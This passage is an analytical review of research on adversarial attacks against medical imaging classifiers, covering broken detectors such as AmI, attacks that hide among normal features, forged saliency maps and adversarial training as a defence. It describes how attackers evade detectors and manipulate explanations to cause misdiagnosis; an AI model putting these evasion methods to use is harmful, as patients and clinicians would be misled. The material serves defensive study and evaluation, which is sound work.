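### A defence that failed against repeated attempts

AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), a well-known attack detector for face recognition, had already used interpretability. Guanhong Tao and his co-authors presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. AmI identifies the neurons that respond to parts of the face people recognise, such as the eyes and nose. It then makes a copy of the network with these neurons strengthened and the others weakened. If the two networks identify different people in the same image, AmI flags it. This is based on the assumption that a genuine identification rests on recognisable features and should survive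 the change.

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concluded that it is not. He ignored the defence and made high-confidence adversarial examples for the original network, with a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255). If AmI's second copy of the network disagreed with the wrong answer, he chose another false identity and tried again. This succeeded for every image, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI's detection rate was therefore 0%, and it wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean images.

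The number of attempts helps explain how the defence could have looked so good. If each attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that about 2.7% succeed and AmI stops the other 97%. A test with one attempt per image would then show excellent detection, even though the defence cannot stop an attacker who keeps trying in private. Anyone with a copy of a diagnostic product, including its detector, could keep trying in this way.

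Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, replied that the result depends on AmI's settings. One setting, $\beta$, controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. For a neuron whose activation is $t$ standard deviations above the minimum, the multiplier is

$$2.15-e^{-t/\beta}.$$

With $t=3$, lowering $\beta$ from its default of 60 to 5 raises the multiplier from 1.20 to 1.60, which makes the two copies of the network differ more. In their reply, the researchers reproduced Carlini's 0% detection at the default setting, but when they changed $\beta$ to 5, AmI detected the four examples they showed.

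They also found that AmI's published results required different values of $\beta$ for different attacks. Against one attack with a visible patch, AmI detected 97% of images at $\beta=8$ and 19% at the default. Against FGSM, it detected 91% of images, the published figure, at $\beta=12$ and 66% at the default. A defender who does not know which attack is coming cannot tune $\beta$ this way.

A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), showed the weakness of $\beta=5$. It reports that AmI detected all 1,320 altered images that had fooled the original network, but also flagged 4,948 (about 92%) of the 5,385 altered images that the network still classified correctly. In total, AmI flagged 93% of the images it received. The 92% is not the false alarm rate on clean photographs, because these images had all been altered, but it suggests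 that AmI's flags reflected little more than its $\beta$ setting.

The comparison with the default setting is also unreliable. In the default run, 13 of 4,264 images had fooled the original network, compared with 1,320 of 6,705 in the run at $\beta=5$. Changing $\beta$ does not affect the original network, and Ma and Ye do not explain the difference. They also found that detection varied with the operating system and the software framework, though they show this with only a few examples.

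Both papers object that Carlini's test considered only the attacks that AmI missed. But Carlini did report false alarms, and neither paper repeated his search against AmI at $\beta=5$. The examples that AmI caught at that setting had got past the old one. The exchange shows that AmI depends heavily on tuning, but it does not restore the claim that the defence is secure.

### Why attacks on medical images stand out

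AmI's failure on faces might not carry over to X-rays, because attacks on medical images are unusually easy to detect. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier detectors caught these attacks with nearly 100% accuracy using the network's internal features. Ma, Niu and colleagues, who compared attacks on medical images and photographs in 2019, were among those who found this.

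For a model with two classes, the explanation lies in the last layer. Let $z_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in the last hidden layer, $w_{i0}$ and $w_{i1}$ its weights for the two classes, and $p_1$ the probability of class 1. If the attacker wants the model to choose class 1, the gradient of the attack's loss is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=(1-p_1)(w_{i0}-w_{i1}).$$

The weights are fixed and $1-p_1$ is always positive, so the gradient for each neuron never changes sign, and every step of the attack pushes its activation in the same direction. After many steps, the activations can lie far outside the range that clean images produce, even though the pixels have hardly changed.

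This reasoning applies to any two-class model, including one for photographs, but medical features seem to be easier to move. Yao and colleagues tested this by altering images to raise or lower a layer's average activation as far as possible within a budget of 1/256. In one late layer of a ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.375 to 2.048 for retinal photographs, but only from 0.19 to 0.264 for CIFAR-10 images. The retinal images were much larger, which gave the attack more pixels to change. However, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the study, found the same pattern when it added chest X-rays and the larger photographs of ImageNet.

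Detectors can find these traces without attributions. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained ordinary image networks to recognise attacked cancer scans. Against PGD attacks with a budget of 0.004, or about 1/255, a ResNet detector was 100% accurate on CT and mammograms and 90% accurate on MRI, similar to the supervised SHAP detectors. Detection was weaker for smaller perturbations, which also did less damage to the diagnosis.

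Joel, Avesta and colleagues also compared detection with adversarial training. They took a mixture of clean and attacked images, removed the images the detector flagged, and measured diagnostic accuracy. They counted clean images that were wrongly removed as errors.

| Defence | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detection | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
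| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

Combining the detector with adversarial training was better than the stronger single defence only on CT, and only by about two points. The detector may remove clean images that the adversarially trained model would have diagnosed correctly. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

It is therefore uncertain whether attributions improve detection at all. Kernel density reached 83% accuracy on Watson and Al Moubayed's PGD images, but an AUC of 100% on Yao and colleagues' chest X-rays. The measures and datasets differ, and Yao's team left out images that the model had already misclassified. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that kernel density could have performed better in the comparison where SHAP-VAE performed best.

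An image can also stand out from clean images without having been attacked. In their extended study, Yao and colleagues inserted artificial lesions into clean images and scored how unusual the resulting features were. The score separated these images from clean ones with an AUC of 85% to 97% on retinal photographs and 94% to nearly 100% on chest X-rays. Most of the lesions did not change the model's diagnosis. A detector that flags anything unusual could therefore flag an image from a patient with a rare disease, and so might one that flags unusual SHAP maps.

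### Hiding an attack among normal features

An attacker can exploit the same sensitivity, because small pixel changes that can move the features a long way can also move them back into the normal range. Yao and colleagues added a term to standard attacks that draws the features in every layer towards those of clean images of the target class. The attack then searches for an image that the model misdiagnoses but whose features look normal.

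They tested this against six detectors, with a budget of 1/256. Besides kernel density, they used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of the clean ones, and local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses distances to neighbouring images. Two more detectors were classifiers trained on clean and attacked features. The sixth, Bayesian uncertainty, measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. The table gives each detector's AUC against a PGD-like attack without a random start, before and after the hiding term was added.

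| Detector | Chest X-ray, ordinary attack | Chest X-ray, hidden attack | Retina, ordinary attack | Retina, hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100% | 73.1% | 99.0% | 74.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 6.4% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 100% | 48.6% | 99.8% | 78.3% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 16.7% | 99.5% | 28.6% |
| Neural network | 100% | 31.8% | 100% | 60.0% |
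| Bayesian uncertainty | 49.9% | 26.1% | 58.9% | 37.4% |

The hidden attack still changed the diagnosis on 90.9% of the chest X-rays and 99.5% of the retinal photographs. If a hospital accepted false alarms on 10% of clean images, no detector in the table would catch more than 7% of the hidden attacks on chest X-rays. On retinal photographs, the best detector would catch about 41%.

An AUC of 0% means that every attacked X-ray looked more typical than every clean one, because the attack had moved the attacked images' features closer to the centre. A defender who knew this could flag images that look too typical, and would catch every attacked image until the attacker aimed for a more ordinary distance from the centre. An AUC near 50%, as with local intrinsic dimensionality on X-rays, is worse for the defender because reversing the rule would not help.

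The attacker in these tests knew the diagnostic model's parameters but not which detector was in use. Attacks designed against one detector tended to leave others working. For example, an attack aimed at the kernel density detector cut its AUC on chest X-rays to 58.2% but left the neural network detector's at 95.6%. The hiding term, however, weakened all the detectors at once, so running several feature-based detectors together would probably not solve the problem.

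Transfer attacks, built on a substitute with the same architecture and training data, had more mixed results. With a budget of 4/256, the AUC of Mahalanobis distance on chest X-rays fell from 95.4% to 85.9% for a ResNet-50, but from 89.2% to 8.6% for VGG-16, another standard network. The extended study also found that attacks were harder to hide in everyday photographs. On CIFAR-10, the same detector's AUC fell only from 91.4% to 82.7%, with a budget of 8/256. Medical images are therefore not necessarily easier to protect just because ordinary attacks on them are easy to detect.

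### Does the result carry over to attributions?

All six detectors used the network's internal features or the variation in its output. None used an attribution method, so applying the result to SHAP-based detectors is an inference, which is stronger for some of those detectors than for others.

For SHAP signatures, the inference is strong. The last hidden layer feeds directly into the class scores, so if the SHAP values explain those scores, the value for neuron $i$ and class $k$ is

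$$\phi_{ik}=w_{ik}\,(z_i-\bar z_i),$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the neuron's average activation over the reference images. The signature is the same set of features, shifted and multiplied by fixed weights. An image with ordinary features must also have an ordinary signature. The formula is also easy to differentiate, which removes the obstacle that Fidel and colleagues expected an attacker to face. If the values explain the final probabilities instead, the formula is only approximate.

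The inference is weaker for the pixel maps that Watson and Al Moubayed used. These maps depend on gradients through the whole network, and two images with similar features can have different gradients. The hiding term also controlled only the average of each feature map, not where the feature appeared. An attacked X-ray could therefore pass the feature-based detectors and still have a SHAP map with important pixels scattered in unusual places.

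Testing whether an attacker could evade the detector would require an attack that changes the diagnosis while keeping the SHAP map normal. Watson and Al Moubayed propose modifying PGD and Carlini–Wagner to minimise changes in the SHAP values, but they leave this to future work. The 88% figure therefore applies to attacks that were not designed to avoid the detector.

One result from the same paper suggests that avoiding detection may be possible. Watson and Al Moubayed also tested their detectors on two collections of patient records, using an attack called LAVA that uses saliency scores to choose which entries to change. SHAP-VAE's accuracy was only 66% on one collection and 53% on the other. The researchers attribute this partly to the attack's use of saliency, which led to smaller changes in the SHAP values. This is weak evidence about X-rays, because LAVA was not designed to evade their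 detector and patient records differ from images in many ways. But it counts against the premise that a successful attack must clearly change the attributions.

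## When the explanation is attacked, and whether robust training helps

Some attacks aim at the explanation directly. They work like PGD with a second term in the loss, which Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, write as

$$L=(1-\gamma)\,L_{pred}+\gamma\,L_{expl}.$$

$L_{pred}$ measures how far the model's answer is from the one the attacker wants, $L_{expl}$ does the same for the saliency map, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The attacker looks for an image within the budget that makes both small. The harm depends on what people use the map for.

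### Three ways to make a map mislead

An attacker can change the explanation map without changing the diagnosis. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) showed that a change too small to notice can greatly alter the map while the model gives the same answer. *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019) included a map altered to display a sentence stating that it was manipulated. Such an attack makes the map unreliable as a guide to location, for example when a doctor uses it to decide where to take a biopsy. It can also lead a clinician to reject a correct diagnosis because the map looks wrong.

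The reverse attack changes the diagnosis but keeps the map. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) forced networks to give a chosen wrong answer with a map that still looked normal. Neither a clinician nor a program can then rely on the map to detect the attack. An attacker can also forge both the diagnosis and the map. A false diagnosis of pneumothorax, with a map that highlights the edge of the lung, may convince a doctor who would have doubted the diagnosis alone.

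The third kind of attack alters the model itself. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, trained networks further so that their saliency maps became misleading, with little loss of accuracy. The images are all genuine, so a detector for altered images would not catch this attack. It also defeats the use of maps to audit a model. Saliency maps once exposed a chest X-ray model that relied on left and right markers, but a developer could hide such a shortcut by training the model so that its maps highlight the lungs instead. *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline* applies a related method to medicine, retraining a COVID-19 X-ray model on poisoned images that contain trigger patches and then examining its explanations.

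### Curvature: why a small change can redraw a map

Many saliency methods build on the gradient, so their maps are only as stable as the gradient is. Dombrowski and colleagues explain the instability geometrically. All the images to which a model gives the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any image points straight out from it. An attacker who moves along the surface leaves the score unchanged. If the surface bends sharply, the outward direction swings round after a very short move, and the map changes with it. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

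$$\nabla S(x+\delta)\approx\nabla S(x)+H\delta .$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how the gradient at each pixel changes when any other pixel changes. Large entries mean strong curvature.

Suppose a model's score depends on the brightness of two patches, $u$ and $v$, both measured from their starting values:

$$S=u+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa v^2 .$$

The gradient is 1 for the first patch and $\kappa v$ for the second. At the start, $v$ is zero and the map highlights only the first patch. The attacker then brightens the second patch by 0.02, about 5/255, which raises $v$ to 0.02. With a curvature $\kappa$ of 1, the second patch's gradient rises to 0.02 and the map looks the same. With a curvature of 100, its gradient rises to 2, so the map highlights the second patch twice as strongly as the first. The score rises by only 0.02 in this case, and darkening the first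 patch by 0.02 restores it exactly.

On a real image, the attack can work with a curvature far below 100, because small changes to many pixels add up, as they do in FGSM. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are instead two unrelated patterns, each spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 greyscale X-ray and scaled to length 1. Changing every pixel by about 1.1/255 then moves $v$ by 1. With a curvature of 1, this makes the second pattern as prominent in the gradient as the first. Restoring the score takes about another 0.6/255 per pixel.

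Most image networks use ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The gradient of such a network stays constant until some value inside it crosses zero, then jumps. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, which smooths ReLU's corner at zero. Its curvature never exceeds $\beta/4$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives steadier explanation maps. But if the developer uses softplus only to draw the map, the map describes a smoothed copy of the model rather than the model that makes the diagnosis. The smoothed copy can also help attackers, because they can use its second derivative to optimise their attack.

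### Chest X-rays with the wrong diagnosis and the right map

Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tried both kinds of image attack on chest X-rays. They used 191,229 frontal images from CheXpert, a public collection, and trained a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121 to recognise five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They tested seven saliency methods on 202 images. One attack reversed the model's answer without changing the saliency map. The other shifted the map towards a square in the top right corner, where no disease would be, while the answer stayed the same.

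The table gives results for five of the methods on DenseNet-121, averaged over the findings. Similarity is the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical maps. The model's AUC was 0.88 both on unaltered images and when the attack targeted only the map.

| Map | AUC, diagnosis attacked | Similarity to original map, diagnosis attacked | Similarity to original map, map attacked | Similarity to the square, map attacked |
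|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| XRAI | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

In one example, the predicted probability of a partly collapsed lung fell from 67.1% to 2% while the maps barely changed. A similarity of 0.83 is high for SmoothGrad. Arun and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.176 between SmoothGrad maps from two separately trained pneumothorax networks. The map for an attacked X-ray can therefore be closer to the original map than an equally good model's map for the unaltered image.

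The attack on the map was just as effective. With all five methods, the forged map resembled the square more than it resembled the original. Grad-CAM's forged map resembled the square least, perhaps because its grid is too coarse to show sharp edges.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues summarise each method by the correlation between the size of the change in the prediction and the size of the change in the map, and they treat values above 0.5 as high. The best method reached 0.26 when the attack targeted the diagnosis and 0.13 when it targeted the map. These are worst-case figures, because the attacks searched for images on which the map does not match the prediction. They do not measure how well maps follow predictions on ordinary X-rays. The researchers also found that several saliency methods could agree with one another and still all fail to reflect the prediction, so comparing methods is not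 a reliable check.

They then tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor, without access to its architecture or parameters. They used three models of their own to build the altered images, then ran the images through the prototype. Its average AUC over four findings fell by 8.6%, and the similarity of its maps stayed above 0.88. This is weaker evidence than the results on their own models. If the attack left most predictions almost unchanged, most maps would be expected to stay much the same too, and the average similarity would be high even if the remaining maps changed a lot. The four X-rays shown in the paper combine a large change in probability with a small change in the map, but four examples cannot show how often that happened.

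Two radiologists also tried to pick out the altered X-ray in each of 270 pairs of original and altered images, after practising on 150 labelled pairs. The one with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right on 121 pairs (44.8%), and the one with two years was right on 63 (23.3%). Guessing on every pair would give about 135 correct answers, so the more experienced radiologist did no better than chance, which weakens the paper's suggestion that experience may help people spot the changes. The other radiologist's score is too low to be explained by guessing. That radiologist may have noticed a real difference but mistaken the altered image for the original, or may have left some pairs unanswered. In a hospital, a radiologist would have no second version of the X-ray for comparison.

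These results are strong evidence that a person cannot rely on a map to reveal an attack, but weaker evidence that software could not detect one. A similarity of about 0.8 leaves some differences between the maps, and a detector trained on SHAP values might find them, because the attack was designed only to keep the maps similar, not to evade a particular detector.

### Deliberate attacks compared with ordinary faults

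A detector must also allow for maps that change without an attack. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, compared deliberate attacks on maps with three ordinary image faults: lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. They used the 224 by 224 versions of MedMNIST's skin photographs, retinal OCT scans and children's chest X-rays. They trained four convolutional networks and four vision transformers, and tested eight saliency methods on the convolutional networks and two on the transformers.

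Their attack reduced the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest in the original map without changing the model's answer. They ran it on 100 images for each method, with a budget of 2/255 and 100 steps. Maps based on the plain input gradient changed the most in their fine detail. On skin photographs and chest X-rays, their similarity to the originals was between 0.27 and 0.38.

The next table compares two other methods on skin photographs. The figures for the three faults cover the whole test set, so they include images where the fault changed the diagnosis.

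| Map | Network | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet-50 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet-121 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | DenseNet-121 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Repetto and colleagues rank SmoothGrad as the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, but the table shows that its maps on ResNet-50 changed by the same amount whether the image had been attacked, compressed or slightly dimmed. SmoothGrad adds random noise every time it runs, so two runs on the same unaltered image might differ almost as much. If so, the attack added little to the change, which is good for anyone using the map as a guide to location. However, this measure would be poor at detecting attacks, since a deliberate attack on the map could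 not be distinguished from a change in contrast.

Grad-CAM++ maps showed the opposite pattern, changing little when the contrast fell and much more under attack. Compression and speckle noise also changed them, but those faults lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 91% to 77% and 73% respectively, so some of the maps probably changed because the diagnosis did. A detector that used Grad-CAM++ maps would have a steadier baseline than one that used SmoothGrad, but it would help only against attackers who let the map change.

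The choice of measure also affects the ranking. Repetto and colleagues introduce an agreement score that blurs both maps slightly, rescales each so its values sum to 1, and compares how the importance is distributed. For input-gradient maps on ResNet-50 and skin photographs, this score was 0.75, while structural similarity was 0.29, because the attack had rearranged the fine detail more than the broad regions. A clinician looks mainly at regions and might not notice the change, though a program that reads pixel values would receive a very different map.

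On vision transformers, the better of the two methods, AttnLRP, kept a similarity of 0.96 to 1.00 on attacked OCT scans but only 0.53 to 0.92 on X-rays. The high values need a stronger test because, on one transformer, the maps of skin photographs kept a similarity of 0.95 under attack but only 0.76 after JPEG compression. Compression can change pixels by more than 2/255, which may explain the gap, but the attack's search may also have become stuck, as PGD does when something masks the gradient.

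### Why adversarial training can sharpen a map

If unstable gradients make explanations easy to attack, adversarial training might help because it limits gradients. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most a small amount $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by roughly $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, as with FGSM. Adversarial training therefore acts approximately like ordinary training with a penalty on that sum. The penalty favours a gradient that is zero for most pixels and concentrated on a few that matter. Because PGD searches the whole neighbourhood of each image, the gradient also has to stay small throughout it, which discourages sharp bends in the loss.

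In the worked example with a thousand weak features, suppose the strong feature is the mean brightness of a region of 2,000 pixels. Each pixel in the region then has a gradient of only $1/2000=0.0005$, a twentieth of the 0.01 at each weak pixel. The ordinary model's input-gradient map therefore shows a thousand scattered dots that are brighter than the region, although the region supplies 0.30 of the total margin of 0.42. Adversarial training removes the weak features, so once the software rescales the map to its new maximum, the region appears as a clean bright patch.

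Rescaling also explains why small gradients do not guarantee a stable map. If adversarial training shrinks every gradient by a factor of ten, the absolute changes shrink too, but a map shows only relative sizes. The gradient can still turn in a completely different direction as easily as before, unless the curvature shrinks by more than the gradient does. Experiments are needed to show whether adversarial training achieves this in a deep network.

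### Skin lesions: an early result judged by eye

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, describe their work as the first to use adversarial training for clearer explanations in medical imaging. They trained a ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet, on 2,400 images to distinguish melanoma from two kinds of harmless lesion, and tested it on 897. They trained the adversarial versions against seven-step PGD with an $L_2$ budget. They recommend a budget of about 4 for an image of roughly 50,000 pixels, which would be about 2.6/255 per value if the attacker spread it evenly over a colour image.

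The maps from the adversarially trained models looked sharper and lay mainly inside the lesion. In some melanomas, they highlighted areas where the colour varied, a sign dermatologists look for. The researchers judged this by eye, on selected images that the models had classified correctly. They measured the models' accuracy, but not how well the maps matched the lesions or the models' reasoning. They argued that the usual numerical tests, which involve altering the image and observing the output, seemed unsuitable for models trained to resist alterations.

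They also show failures, with some maps highlighting hairs or dark areas of the photograph and others showing mostly noise. Two models that differed only in the random order of their training images gave noticeably different maps. The effect of the budget depended on the saliency method. Input-gradient maps tended to be clearest at budgets between 3 and 5, while Grad-CAM gave a clear map at 1.5 and generally uninformative ones at other settings.

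Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own best budget that gives the clearest explanation. Choosing a budget that way would be circular, because each budget produces a different model, and picking the model with the most convincing map would hide cases in which a model relies on the wrong evidence. In one of their examples, the map highlighted hairs at a budget of 1 and the lesion at larger budgets. Training with larger budgets may have made the model ignore the hairs, which would be a real improvement, but the maps alone are not enough to show this.

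In a further experiment, they took an adversarially trained network and retrained its later layers on unaltered images. Retraining roughly the last half of the network raised accuracy by 3% over the adversarially trained model, though it remained below that of ordinary training, and the maps looked less noisy. They did not measure how well the retrained model resisted attack, so the clearer maps are not evidence that it stayed robust.

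### Is a sharper map a more faithful one?

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, warns that looking at maps is not enough to establish whether they are faithful to the model. Radiologists in the study by Han and colleagues rated adversarially trained models higher, but those ratings concern localisation, so they do not establish faithfulness either.

In the example with the weak features, both maps are faithful, since each shows the true gradient of its own model. The second looks better because the model has changed. That can be a benefit, because a model that uses fewer and larger features is easier to check. But the same training would also let the model keep using a chest tube, a ruler beside a mole or a letter in the corner of the image, since these are large, bright and hard to erase with a small perturbation. The map would then be a sharp and faithful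 picture of a bad model, and a reader who took sharpness as a sign of sound reasoning would be misled.

The difference is hard to measure because the result of covering the highlighted regions depends on the size of the patches and on what replaces them. If an adversarially trained model reacts less to any disturbance than an ordinary one, its confidence will also fall less when a tester covers a region, even if its map is just as accurate. A fair comparison would need to measure each model's map against random maps for the same model.

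### Training against attacks on explanations

Hahnemann and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, ran the most thorough of these tests of adversarial training as a defence for explanations. They used CIFAR-10, a small ResNet with 20 layers, and Grad-CAM maps, with a budget of 8/255. They compared three standard forms of adversarial training: PGD training, TRADES, and MART, which gives extra weight to images the model finds difficult. They also added a term to each that penalises changes in the map. For PGD training, the loss becomes

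$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(h_\theta(\tilde x),h_{\theta'}(x)\big).$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the attacked image, $h_\theta$ is the map from the model in training, $h_{\theta'}$ is the map from the original model, and $d$ is the mean squared difference between the two. The second term penalises the new model when its explanation of an attacked image differs from the original model's explanation of the clean one. Two existing defences, ATEX and CRC, are designed to stabilise explanations without training on worst-case attacks.

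The researchers first tried an attack that raised the loss on the correct class as far as possible. That loss can grow without limit, and it overwhelmed the term meant to preserve the explanation map. When the attack had to keep the map in place, the undefended network still classified 62.8% of images correctly. When they instead targeted the wrong class with the highest score, accuracy fell to 0% and the maps hardly changed. The first attack alone would therefore have made the network seem robust when it was not. For the final tests, they tuned the attack separately for each defended model and ran it for 500 steps.

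The table gives the main results as percentages. "Forged" is the share of images on which the attacker left the model's answer unchanged while making the explanation map look like a chosen square. Seven people judged sample maps to set the threshold for a successful forgery.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, answer attacked and map kept | Accuracy, answer and map both attacked | Forged maps, answer kept |
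|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| PGD | 76.1 | 35.0 | 35.1 | 0.3 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 31.2 | 31.5 | 0.3 |
| MART | 74.6 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 0.1 |
| ATEX | 87.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 30.8 |
| CRC | 77.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 38.4 |

Ordinary adversarial training almost eliminated forged maps, although it included no attacks on explanations. Adding a special term for the map did not help. PGD training that used this term and trained on map-forging attacks still let the attacker forge 99.9% of maps. It also took about six times as long per pass through the data, because attacks on explanations need more steps and each step has to compute a map.

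That failure may reflect poor tuning as much as a flaw in the idea. Hahnemann and colleagues acknowledge that their search for good settings did not produce satisfactory results against these attacks, and TRADES with the extra terms held forgeries to 0.2% while keeping 88.1% accuracy on unaltered images. However, that model was trained on attacks that leave the answer unchanged, so it had little protection against attacks that change it, and its accuracy was 3.0% when the attacker targeted both the answer and the map.

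With PGD training, accuracy was higher, at 45.5%, under an attack that ignored the map, but this figure overstates the model's robustness. An attacker who ignores the map can also use any image that fools the model while preserving the map, so the true accuracy under attack can be no more than about 35%. The ordinary attack was evidently weaker than the one designed to preserve the map.

Hahnemann and colleagues do not know why standard adversarial training works so well on maps. Curvature may be only part of the answer, and their use of Grad-CAM may be another part. In a network that averages its last feature maps and takes a weighted sum, Grad-CAM's weights for the class scores are fixed, so the map can change only if the features do. Adversarial training may stabilise the features without doing much for a map that follows the gradient back to every pixel, so the results may not hold for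 input gradients or SHAP values. Hahnemann and colleagues also leave larger images and networks to future work. Their loss of 12 to 17 points on unaltered images is at least as large as the highest loss that Mouton and colleagues measured on medical images, though Hahnemann and colleagues used twice the budget.

### Whether the two defences add up

Combining adversarial training with a check on the explanation map would be most useful if the check caught the attacks that got past the training. In the Karlsruhe experiment, the attack that kept the map in place lowered the PGD-trained model's accuracy from 76.1% to 35.0%, adding errors on about 41% of all images. If a detector independently caught 88% of those errors, about 5% of all images would still get through, but the full 41% would get through if the attack hid its effect on the map and the detector found nothing.

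The maps in that experiment are more consistent with the second outcome. Their mean squared difference from the clean maps averaged 0.017. Even if all of the change fell on the 41% of images with new errors, the average for those would be about 0.041. Both figures are below 0.084, the threshold under which a forged map counted as close to the target square. A person checking the maps would probably have seen little wrong. A trained detector might do better, but it would have to distinguish a small change from the ordinary variation between images.

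Adversarial training could make attacks harder to detect. An ordinary attack that ignored the map changed it by 0.061 on average in the undefended network and by 0.035 in the PGD-trained one. Part of this drop comes from failed attacks, where a clinician wants the map to stay stable. Rodriguez and colleagues saw the same thing in sample images from their small, more robust network, whose maps changed little under attack because its answers also changed little. A detector needs the map to change when the answer does. Training that makes all maps steadier does not ensure this, and it may weaken the signal from successful attacks.

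An attacker with the model's parameters can therefore search for one image that defeats both defences. Both also weaken as the allowed perturbation grows, because the attacker has more room to change the model's answer and then repair the explanation map. Adversarial training does help protect maps used to show location, at least for Grad-CAM on small photographs, and it leaves fewer successful attacks for a detector to miss. It does not protect against someone who alters the model after training, or against a developer who trains it to hide its use of a shortcut.

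## Whether clinicians can use explanations to catch a wrong output

Even if no software can detect an attack, a doctor who sees the saliency map beside the diagnosis might notice that something is wrong. Regulators have a similar hope for explanations in general. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that FDA guidance asks developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

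A clinician can use an explanation map to stop an attack only if the map looks different from that of a genuine image, the clinician notices the difference, and the clinician then overrules the model. Suppose 60% of attacked images had an odd-looking map, clinicians noticed half of those, and they overruled the model in half of the cases they noticed. They would stop only 15% of attacks. Many genuine images also have odd-looking maps, so clinicians would have to avoid overruling correct diagnoses of those images.

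An attacker can make the first step fail, since some attacks change the diagnosis but leave the map almost unchanged. Clinicians might still catch cruder attacks. But most researchers have tested these steps with biased or mistaken models rather than attacked images. Their results are only indirect evidence about the claim because an attacker, unlike an ordinary source of error, can choose the patient, the wrong answer and often the map.

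### Whether wrong diagnoses have odd-looking maps

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested the first step on ordinary mistakes. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both models on images from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false alarms.

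Each map's score was the share of its highlighting that fell on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the highlighting, the score is 1.6. A score of 1 means the map favours the chest no more than the background. If wrong findings had implausible maps, those maps would score lower than the maps for correct findings.

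The plausibility of a Grad-CAM map was mostly a poor guide to whether the finding was correct. The plausibility score's AUC for separating correct findings from false alarms was close to chance, between 0.48 and 0.54, in five of the six combinations of model and site, and 0.62 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. The model's own confidence did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.69. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's findings were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half of the findings reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps reduced it to 50.3%.

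A false alarm usually arises because something in the chest resembles disease, so we would expect the map to highlight the chest. The score is also too crude to detect when a map highlights the wrong part of a lung, which a radiologist might notice. Chapagai and colleagues did not test any readers. Their advice to rely on the model's confidence instead makes sense for ordinary errors but not for attacks, which can make a model confident in a wrong answer.

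### Clinicians shown a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested the next two steps in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

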